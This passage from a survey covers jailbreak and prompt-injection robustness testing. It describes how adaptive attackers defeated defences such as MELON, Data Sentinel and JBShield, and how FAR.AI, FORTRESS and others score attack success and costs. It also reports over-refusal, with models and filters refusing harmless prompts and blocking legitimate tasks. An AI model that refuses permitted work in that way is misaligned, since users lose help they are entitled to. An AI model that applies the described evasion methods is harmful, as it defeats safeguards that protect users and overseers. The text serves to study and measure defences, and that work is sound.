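Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change the model through training. Circuit Breakers teaches it to disrupt its own processing of harmful material, and the other two teach it to ignore instructions in untrusted text. MetaSecAlign had reported that static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 100% of the time against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Many of its attacks imitated messages from the system.

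Training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist whatever those attacks have in common, which may be their style rather than their purpose. Suppose the publisher trains its chatbot on a thousand role-play prompts that ask for the murderer's name. The chatbot can pass a test made of similar prompts by refusing role-play, and still answer a note that claims to come from the copy editor. Ordinary users would send such a note only by chance, but an attacker looks for the cases that the training left out. Researchers had earlier found the same problem with image classifiers, which became meaningfully more robust only when they were trained on new attacks computed against them throughout training, not on ready-made ones. Even then, they resisted only the types of attack used in training.

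OpenAI has applied that lesson to language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that collections of known attacks are too small and that models quickly overfit to them. They therefore trained an attacker and a varied group of defending models together. In each round, the attacker can alter one part of what a defender reads, such as a search result, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if the attack works and changes only what a real attacker could change. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. The training used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, but the researchers still describe robustness as far from solved.

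Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. Many of the attacks that got past them resembled routine office notes, such as a reminder to delete a temporary file after moving a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch these would also block many genuine notes. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, at 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still do better than the others if someone adjusted it to block fewer harmless inputs.

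Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the detector fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. The reinforcement-learning attacker got around this by subtly redefining the target model's task, so that the detector still repeated the word while the target did what the attacker wanted. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text. Against MELON on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used no knowledge of the defence succeeded in 76% of scenarios. A search that used knowledge of how MELON works succeeded in 95%, by finding injections that told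 the agent to behave normally when summarising.

With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack in every scenario, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of them. A developer who added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with the static attack would therefore have reported a perfect score. Spotlighting appeared to reduce the adaptive search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini to 47%, but the search varies considerably between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would raise the success rates.

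People collectively broke all 29 scenarios that they and the search both attacked, while the search broke 69%. The comparison favours people, because it pools everyone who tried a scenario but gives the search a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. Individual submissions rarely succeeded. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% did.

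The success rates for the 12 defences cannot be used to rank them, because the tests, models and attackers differ. Nasr and colleagues also set no limit on the attacker's resources, because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. This is a strict standard for a chatbot whose provider can ban a user after repeated failures, although many of the attacks needed only a few dozen queries. A more serious objection is that the search had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a public product would normally hide. However, participants in the competition also got past the filters hundreds of times, so the attacks did not depend entirely on that information.

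Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a larger defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The 12 defences did not include designs such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before the agent reads untrusted text. In 2026, Davies and colleagues showed that automated search can also beat classifiers that companies have deployed.

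### Reasoning models as attackers

Building the attacks on the 12 defences required specialists. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tried a much simpler method. They instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models, and left each attacker to plan and conduct a ten-turn conversation. The attackers usually started with harmless messages and escalated gradually, often using flattery or claiming to be doing research. Three models, two of which were also targets, scored the replies from 0 to 5. Only a 5, given for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow, counted as a success.

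The headline success rate of 97.14% means that at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded for 68 of the 70 harmful requests. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only 2 of the 70 requests, even with all four attackers' results combined, while DeepSeek-V3 gave one to 63. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, no model gave a top-scoring answer to more than 3, so the attackers' conversations with the targets made a large difference.

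The choice of attacker mattered almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 235B often explained its strategy to the model it was supposed to deceive. Similarly, when Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write prompt injections, it sometimes refused and sometimes wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. Replacing it with GPT-5 raised the success rate of general-purpose injections against Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2%. A low success rate can therefore reflect the attacker's safety training as well as the strength of the target.

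GPT-5 was a much harder target than Qwen3-4B. The same kind of injection succeeded in only 4.7% of trials against it, although repeated attempts succeeded at least once in 30% of the 80 task combinations. Injections disguised as urgent system commands worked well on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. Those that succeeded on GPT-5 looked like content the agent would expect to find, such as payment details in a bill. Filters that look for commanding language may miss these attacks because they contain little of it.

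By 2026, automated attackers could outperform people in some tests. Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when asked for a single attack, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios. In a separate experiment, they had an attacker either make independent attempts or learn from each reply, with the same number of queries. The attacker succeeded more often when it could learn, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. Estimates based on independent attempts, like those in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, may therefore understate what a persistent attacker can do.

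In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested how results depend on the attacker's strength. Sixteen agents worked in pairs on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and their best attempts. They tried to make the target model use a tool unrelated to the user's task, such as one for recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions so that a model had to ignore an instruction because of where it came from, and could not pass simply by recognising danger.

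Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant target. When three older Gemini models were used as attackers, it withstood the first 150 queries in all 100 scenarios. When it attacked a copy of itself, the copy withstood 150 queries in 87 scenarios and the full attack of 320 queries in 66. A developer who had tested it only with the older models would have recorded no successful attacks in the first 150 queries. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, withstood the full attack in one scenario each.

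Attackers also benefited from experience. Kurakin and colleagues normally gave their agents a fixed list of strategies that had worked before. With that list, Gemini 4 Argon failed to defeat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34 of 100 scenarios after 150 queries. When the agents instead started with an empty list and added each new success to it, that number fell to 5. Letting a weaker attacker read the target's reasoning also helped, reducing the resistance of Gemini 4 Argon, here the target, from 100% to 92% at 150 queries. All the Gemini models ran without Google's additional safeguards, so a complete product should do better. A model might also resist a harmful instruction more firmly than a harmless one.

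### JBShield broken and rebuilt

In a single study, researchers attacked and then repaired a defence called JBShield, which computes two scores from a model's activations. The "toxic" score measures how closely the activations resemble those produced by harmful requests, and the "jailbreak" score does the same for known jailbreaks. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its designers reported that adaptive versions of GCG never succeeded against it on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B, but they did not publish the details of those attacks.

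Derya and Sunar wrote their own attacks, using full knowledge of the defence and 100 requests from HarmBench. They first altered GCG to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, but this rarely worked because JBShield flagged nearly every prompt. They then tried to lower JBShield's scores. JBShield flags a prompt only when its jailbreak score and toxic score are both high, so an attacker has to lower only one. Lowering the jailbreak score was easy but produced no harmful answers, whereas lowering the toxic score produced many.

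Their final attack both lowered the toxic score and weakened refusal, and its reported success rate was 53.4%. That rate counts only the 88 requests for which the attack produced a candidate string, so it succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. The simpler attack, which targeted only the toxic score, produced strings for 94 requests and had a reported rate of 50%, which is also 47 successes. Adding the second aim therefore did not make the attack succeed on more requests, although the paper presents the combined attack as stronger. Another component of JBShield, which adjusts the model's activations to restore refusal, reduced the reported rate to 30.7%. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples did not stop the attack.

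Derya and Sunar noticed that the successful attacks left an unusual pattern across the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. The attacks pushed the activations away from their usual alignment with that direction at one layer, but could not fully control what later layers did with the result. JBShield did not detect this inconsistency because it computed each score from only one layer.

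Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures alignment with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It compares these with the numbers for ordinary harmless prompts and for ordinary harmful ones. The distance from a prompt's numbers *f* to either group is

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is the group's average and Σ describes how its numbers vary together. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. An undisguised harmful request is close to one of them and passes, but the model's own training should make it refuse. Because RTV looks for anything unusual, its designers do not need examples of jailbreaks to set it up.

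RTV caught all 164 attack strings that Derya and Sunar had collected from their attacks on JBShield. They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The attacker has to change the activations enough to stop the model refusing while keeping them similar to those of a harmless prompt, and these aims conflict. The successes usually came early, which suggests that a few requests were easy and that running the attack for longer would have broken the rest only slowly.

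The improvement comes with a high rate of false alarms. Derya and Sunar set RTV to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, around a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported on ordinary traffic. When they limited false alarms to 1%, RTV caught 81% of the attack strings. It caught only 58% of the prompts written by PAIR, compared with JBShield's 77%, because fluent prose produces activations much like those of harmless requests. Both adaptive attacks on RTV were versions of GCG, so nobody has yet measured how well it would resist a language model that revised its prose to evade it. The study used only one model, which had 8 billion parameters.

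### The case for adaptive testing

A static attack can have a low success rate because the defence is strong or because the attack is out of date. An adaptive test makes the second explanation less likely, which is why *Claudini* proposes attacks written by research agents as the minimum test for any new defence. But an adaptive attack may still fail only because the attacker was weak, as the older Gemini models were against Gemini 4 Argon. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat surviving adaptive attacks as necessary for a claim of robustness, but not as proof of it.

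Attack success also depends on the attacker's budget. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for prompt injection, reports the attack success rate at each budget, as OpenAI does for one of its jailbreak tests. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to its own attacks fell by 21 percentage points as the budget rose from 150 to 320 queries.

Some defenses can withstand an attacker who adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups, each protecting a few secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A filter can easily check for a known secret, but harmful advice can take countless forms,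 so the result does not extend to it.

A test also has to measure how much a defence interferes with legitimate use. PIGuard's relatively good result is less impressive given the number of legitimate tasks it prevented. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the rules the defence enforces. Testers record how often attacks succeed, how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, how much the defence slows it down, and how often it asks the user to approve an action. Approval requests are inconvenient and give an attacker a chance to deceive the user.

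Other researchers often cannot repeat these experiments. Many teams keep their attacking models and code private because criminals could use them. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker for prompt injection that they could download and run. That attacker succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's full defences, while a version of their own attacker succeeded in 6 with 25 queries per scenario. A developer with a new model may therefore be unable to run the attack that defeated an earlier model.

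## Standard test suites run across models and conditions

Adaptive attacks work well for testing one defence, but they are poorly suited to comparing models because each laboratory uses its own attacker, goals and test of success. A standard test suite fixes all three in advance so that testers can run it on many models. Most suites use static attacks because they are easy to repeat. As the AgentDojo results showed, a defence that stops static attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

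HarmBench and StrongREJECT are two of the older suites. HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to harmful requests and judges the replies with its own classifier. Another leaderboard tests models on HarmBench's requests without any attack. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists that version as saturated, which usually means scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models. The requests in a suite matter as much as the attacks. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, collected only unambiguously harmful questions and found that attacks were less successful at getting harmful answers to these than to the questions in StrongREJECT.

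### How FAR.AI built its attacks

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, prepared 1,500 attacks and ran them on leading models from four companies in June and July 2026. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, as well as three older models.

The attacks combine 67 techniques. The 23 core strategies carry the forbidden request, for instance by presenting it as a gap to fill in a technical document. Another 21 techniques are additions, such as a false claim of authority. The 17 transformations convert text into a code, another language or an image, and the 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the first reply. An attack on the publisher's chatbot might present the novel as a plot summary with the last line missing, add a claim that the user is the book's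 editor, and then ask for more detail regardless of how the chatbot replied.

FAR.AI took most of the techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because providers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks.

A finished attack, which FAR.AI calls a variant, has one core strategy, any number of compatible additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. Stacking transformations tends to produce text that the model can't read. Even with that limit, more than 100 million variants are possible. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500, choosing additions and transformations that had worked before. Both sets covered all 23 core strategies roughly equally.

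The attacker's goals are 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful aim openly. The other half are technical requests that must be harmful regardless of why someone asks. "How to get a gun to shoot a crowd" would not qualify because, without the stated purpose, it is an ordinary question about buying a gun. This rule prevents a jailbreak from counting as a success just because it gives a question an innocent purpose. Two outside experts rated each technical request. They disagreed more about those on chemistry and explosives, where industry and teaching use much of the same knowledge.

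Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would take 540,000 attempts per model, so FAR.AI filtered the variants in three stages. It first ran every variant on eight requests per domain, and a variant advanced in a domain if it worked on at least four. Variants that advanced then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests. Finally, FAR.AI ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them (75%).

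The first stage removes most weak variants and few strong ones. A variant that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight randomly chosen requests, while one that works on 20% has about a 6% chance.

### Which models held

Of the 1,000 random variants, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert variants, 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

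The red-teamer's experience mostly produced stronger attacks on the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the average success rates of the random and expert variants had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. A developer who can't afford an expert could still use random variants to find which domains need work, but would badly underestimate how easily attacks succeed there.

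Without any attack, the four models performed similarly. FAR.AI sent each plain request ten times and counted it as a failure if any of the ten replies was harmful. Grok 4.5 failed on 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Testing only plain requests would have given little indication that hundreds of the attack variants could bypass the safeguards of two of these models.

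In biology, unlike the other domains, no random variant was universal for the weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Input filters are a likely reason. When FAR.AI sent plain biological requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's system blocked at least 97% of them before the model began to answer, compared with fewer than 3% of requests in the other four domains. For Grok 4.5, more than 80% of biological requests were blocked, but almost none of those on explosives or cyberattacks were. FAR.AI did not test the models with the filters off, so this explanation remains an inference.

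In some domains, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted harmful requests with little help from such blocking. OpenAI's system stopped fewer than 3% of plain chemical requests before the model answered, so refusal training or later checks must have prevented most of the harmful answers there. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 plain requests to Claude Fable 5.

All the models received the same variants and requests through their providers' APIs, and the same judges scored the replies. FAR.AI ran most models at high reasoning effort because models that reason longer are generally harder to jailbreak. It screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, which should have made them easier to break, but still found no jailbreaks for either.

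FAR.AI left out attacks that are revised after each reply, because searching this way for every variant and request would have cost too much. It also did not test the models as agents with tools, and it did not check whether their answers were correct. The clean results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to static attacks in a chat.

FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards around the same techniques. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of them reliably produces usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that a developer whose model fails has left out defences that competitors have already publicly described and deployed, but it does not treat a pass as proof of security.

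### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's simplest measure of cost is the money it spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, random search cost about $58 per jailbreak. It found 63 jailbreaks, so the total was about $3,650, or about $3.65 for each of the 1,000 candidates tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were $278 per jailbreak, about $5,000 in total and $5 per candidate. Testing a candidate cost only about 37% more on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so most of the difference between $58 and $278 arises because jailbreaks were three and a half times rarer on that model.

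The $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, describes it as enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. This is misleading because no variant was universal in biology.

A simple average also treats ten versions of one trick as ten discoveries. In an appendix to the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI therefore estimates what an attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak. This attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and continues with those that work on at least half. A surviving candidate has to pass a test of 103 requests. That is enough to have an 80% chance of accepting a variant that works 85% of the time, with only a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time. The estimated cost is

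cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V/W) × r,

where c is the average price of an attempt and s is the average chance that a candidate passes the 8-request screen. V is the number of candidates, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and r is a correction for redundancy. If one candidate in ten passes the screen, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103.

To calculate r, FAR.AI compares the techniques in each pair of candidates. Their overlap ρ is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques common to every candidate. If *n* successful candidates are equally strong and every pair has the same overlap, the correction simplifies to

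r = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

If ten successful candidates have nothing in common, r is 1 and the estimate is unchanged. If each pair shares half its techniques, r is 5.5. If all ten are identical, r is 10 and the estimate is the same as if there had been only one successful candidate.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
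| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

In its launch statement, FAR.AI named cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. But by the new measure in the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 was jailbroken. Heavy overlap among the cyber jailbreaks may partly explain the reversal.

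The redundancy correction is debatable. Someone who draws jailbreaks at random from FAR.AI's pool will find one that works just as quickly even if the working ones are similar, so multiplying by r overstates what that person would spend. Overlap matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop ten similar jailbreaks with one repair.

Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it could not calculate an average and gave a lower bound instead. If a share *p* of candidates were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none among *n* would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 candidates in 1,000 would work, but can't rule out 1 in 1,000. Testing more candidates without success would raise the bound even if the model stayed the same. The bound covers only variants that FAR.AI's toolkit can produce.

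The $14,200 bound may be too high for an attacker who screens candidates first. FAR.AI gives the same bound for that attacker as for one who runs the full test on every candidate, so the figure appears to include 103 attempts per candidate. If almost every candidate failed after 8 attempts, the formula would give a bound closer to $1,100. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold compares the $14,200 with the simple average of $58, which comes from a different calculation.

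The ranking of the models by cost is more reliable than the dollar amounts. FAR.AI varied the size of the screen, the threshold for a universal jailbreak and several other settings, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI warns that an attacker without its toolkit would face different costs.

### How a judge decides that an attack worked

Early test suites often looked for words such as "sorry" and counted any reply without them as a successful attack. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTRESS* that a model may refuse in one paragraph and comply in the next. Most suites now use a language model to read the whole reply.

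FAR.AI has GPT-5.4-mini judge each reply in three separate tasks, scoring from 0 to 1 how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contains. An attack succeeds only if the first two scores are at least 0.75 and the checklist score is at least 0.5. In the publisher's case, a chatbot that named the murderer in a different novel would pass on compliance but fail on relevance. A reply that hinted at "someone close to the family" might be relevant but would contain too few of the details on the checklist.

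Members of FAR.AI's red team checked the judges by labelling 600 replies by hand. The judges' verdicts matched the final labels 89% of the time. The judges counted 8 of 354 failed attacks as successes, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of 246 real successes, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. The labellers were not specialists in weapons or biology, but when two of them read the same reply, they usually agreed.

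The initial error rates were higher, at 2.9% and 28.5%. FAR.AI had people relabel the 84 replies on which the judges and the first labellers disagreed, without showing them the earlier verdicts, and the new labels matched the judges' verdicts on 18. Nobody relabelled the replies on which the judges and first labellers had agreed. Some of those labels may also have been wrong, so the final error rates may be slightly too low.

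False positives hardly affect the count of universal jailbreaks. If a variant never worked, the judges would record it as working on about 2% of requests, far below the 75% threshold. False negatives affect the count much more, because if the judges missed 23.6% of successes at random, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold.

In biology, the judges missed a third of the real successes. These misses can't be spread evenly across variants. If they were, a variant that worked on every request would score about 67%, too low to qualify as a universal jailbreak, but ten expert variants did qualify for the older Grok 4.3. Judges may find it easier to recognise the full, clear answers that the best variants produce. Their errors may still help explain why no biological variants qualified for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In cyber, the judges missed only 11% of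 the real successes, so the scoring may account for part of the difference between the domains.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't distinguish a minor lapse from a disaster. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli describe a more detailed system in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), a guide from the data and testing company Scale AI. Graders first rate how harmful the request is from the prompt alone, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate the reply by how much work remains for the user, who would still have to write the code after reading an explanation of an attack but would only have to choose a target if given working code.

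The two ratings together determine the failure's severity. If a user asks for help checking their own software and receives a working tool that scans for weaknesses, Scale AI rates the failure as medium. If the user has named a victim, it rates providing the same tool as a critical failure. Graders score the whole conversation because an attacker can obtain a tool in pieces that each look harmless.

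### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

FAR.AI's judges check whether a reply is specific and on topic, but not whether it is correct. Their checklists come from answers by a jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which could have made mistakes. A confident but useless recipe might therefore count as a success.

Researchers disagree about how often jailbreaking makes a model's answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues found in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) that it can. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard*, Zhu and colleagues found in *Jailbroken frontier models retain their capabilities* (2026) that the loss in quality disappears as models become more capable. The answer affects how developers should interpret a test, because a high attack success rate exaggerates the danger if jailbroken answers are usually poor.

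Both findings could be right. Cunningham and colleagues measured the large loss on a 2025 model, using attacks that disguised the exchange. Decoding a disguised question and encoding the reply make the task harder, but a stronger model may be able to do both and still answer accurately. An attack that only puts the request in a false setting adds less difficulty, so it may reduce accuracy only slightly, even in a weaker model.

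This is difficult to test directly because nobody can responsibly try out a weapon recipe. Researchers can instead use hard but harmless questions with known answers, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and assume that accuracy on dangerous questions falls by a similar amount. Computer code is easier to check. Scale AI recommends testing the model as an agent that writes and runs code, then having cybersecurity experts judge what it has built.

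FAR.AI argues that developers should not rely on poor answers as a safeguard. It also doubts that differences in answer quality could explain why two models had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and the others had none. That reasoning is reasonable for ranking the models, but it doesn't establish how much a criminal would gain from any particular jailbreak.

### Scoring refusals of harmless requests

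FAR.AI's leaderboard tests models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Claude Fable 5's provider blocked every plain request, but that result can't show how many legitimate chemists or security engineers the same filters block.

*FORTRESS*, a test suite that Scale AI published in 2025, measures both kinds of failure. It has 500 harmful prompts written by human red-teamers, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks for an account of a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, and the harmful one asks for a modern version in which the thieves disable today's security systems. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous reply would contain.

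Knight and colleagues ran the suite on 26 models from 2025 and earlier, and models with lower risk scores tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14.09 out of 100, but it refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. DeepSeek-R1 refused almost none of them and had the highest risk score, 78.05. OpenAI's o1 was between the two, with a risk score of 21.69 and a refusal rate of 5.2%.

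Which of these models is best depends on how much weight the harmless prompts receive. Suppose a tester subtracts each score from 100 and averages the results. With equal weights, o1 scores 86.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 82.1. If the harmful prompts receive three-quarters of the weight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads by 84.0 to 82.4. The order changes when the harmful prompts receive about 69% of the weight.

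Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index in December 2026 that uses a weighted average of this kind. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. It draws on versions of four public suites, including *FORTRESS*, and on the company's own test of common jailbreak techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as political bias, where people disagree about the right answer. This makes the scores easier to defend, but readers can learn little from them about how a model handles borderline requests.

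The way a test suite counts filtered prompts can distort its scores. On the *FORTRESS* leaderboard, Scale Labs assigns a risk score of zero when the provider's filter blocks a harmful prompt, but does not count a refusal when the filter blocks a harmless one. A provider could therefore get a perfect result on both measures by blocking every prompt before it reached the model. Counting every blocked harmless prompt as a refusal would remove this advantage.

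Scale AI's later guide counts over-refusal as a failure because most people who ask for help with cybersecurity are developers, students and defenders. Its testers write each topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases. For example, a model that refuses to explain how ransomware works fails, even if it also refuses to write ransomware.

### How the choice of conditions changes a ranking

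A newer model can be safer in one domain and weaker in others. FAR.AI's expert variants included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, including malware, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Researchers can also choose whether to measure how well a model resists attack or how much an attack weakens it. MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, measures the second with its Resilience Gap. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share under attack. The same judges score both runs, so a change of judge can't create a gap.

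MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models. Under attack, 35 of the 39 received a lower safety grade. Five models that accept both images and text had an average gap of 25.27 points.

Ranking models by the gap can be misleading. Suppose one model's share of safe answers falls from 98% to 80% under attack, and another's falls from 60% to 55%. The second model has the smaller gap, 5 points against 18, but it gives unsafe answers more than twice as often under attack. The gap is more useful for showing a developer how much an ordinary safety test leaves out.

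The suite has other limits. Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models and did not name them. The requests came from a practice set that MLCommons provides for developing models, so some of the models may already have learned to refuse them. MLCommons had planned a full version for early 2026, but its benchmark page describes the jailbreak suite as a draft release. The suite uses an improved subset of the judges from MLCommons' original safety test, which were tuned to avoid passing harmful answers as safe. FAR.AI's judges tend to pass harmful answers as safe, so the two suites could judge the same borderline reply differently.

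Comparisons between open and closed models depend on which safeguards the testers include. Scale AI ran 1,849 cyber misuse prompts on six models in September 2026. An open-weight model did worst, giving harmful and usable answers to 44% of the prompts. Oathout and colleagues report rates below 16% for every closed model from a leading developer, and below 1% for the best two.

For its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters. This puts open-weight models at a disadvantage, but the approach is sound because a criminal who downloads one can leave the filters out. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters would need a different test.

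An attack may also work better on the model it was developed on and that model's close relatives, which would make other models look safer than they are. Knight and colleagues tried to limit this bias by developing about a fifth of their prompts on models from each of four companies and the remaining fifth on models from other developers.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by a company that tests AI models, uses attacks from its public competitions and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It reports the chance that a single attempt will get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, using both one-message and longer attacks. These are its results for three models released in November 2026:

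| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three were slightly easier to break in biology than in chemistry. In FAR.AI's tests, however, biology was the only domain in which Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the random variants. The suites tested different models and also counted successful attacks differently. FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests, while Gray Swan counts every break. A model could therefore have many small gaps in biology without having one that an attacker could reuse for most requests.

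A judge with FAR.AI's false-positive rate would report breaks in 2.3% of attempts on a model that never broke, so a difference of one percentage point between two strong models may depend on the judge's accuracy. Even a real rate of 1% or 2% per attempt can give a persistent attacker a good chance of success, as explained in the section on theory.

Tests can also miss a weakness if they use too few turns. Cisco (2026) argues that suites such as HarmBench and MLCommons' AILuminate understate the risk from attackers who keep revising their requests, because those suites use only one message per test. Cisco sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits what Hagendorff and colleagues found when they let reasoning models attack over ten turns. Cisco recommends that developers publish attack success rates for each type of strategy with every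 release, and that people review any model whose rate differs by more than 15 percentage points between testing regimes.

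## Simulated tasks for agents that read untrusted content

The suites described so far judge a model by what it writes, but an agent can also do harm by acting, for instance by emailing a confidential file to a stranger. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. Testing these attacks on a real inbox would be reckless, so researchers build simulated workplaces and plant hostile text in them.

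### One scenario from start to score

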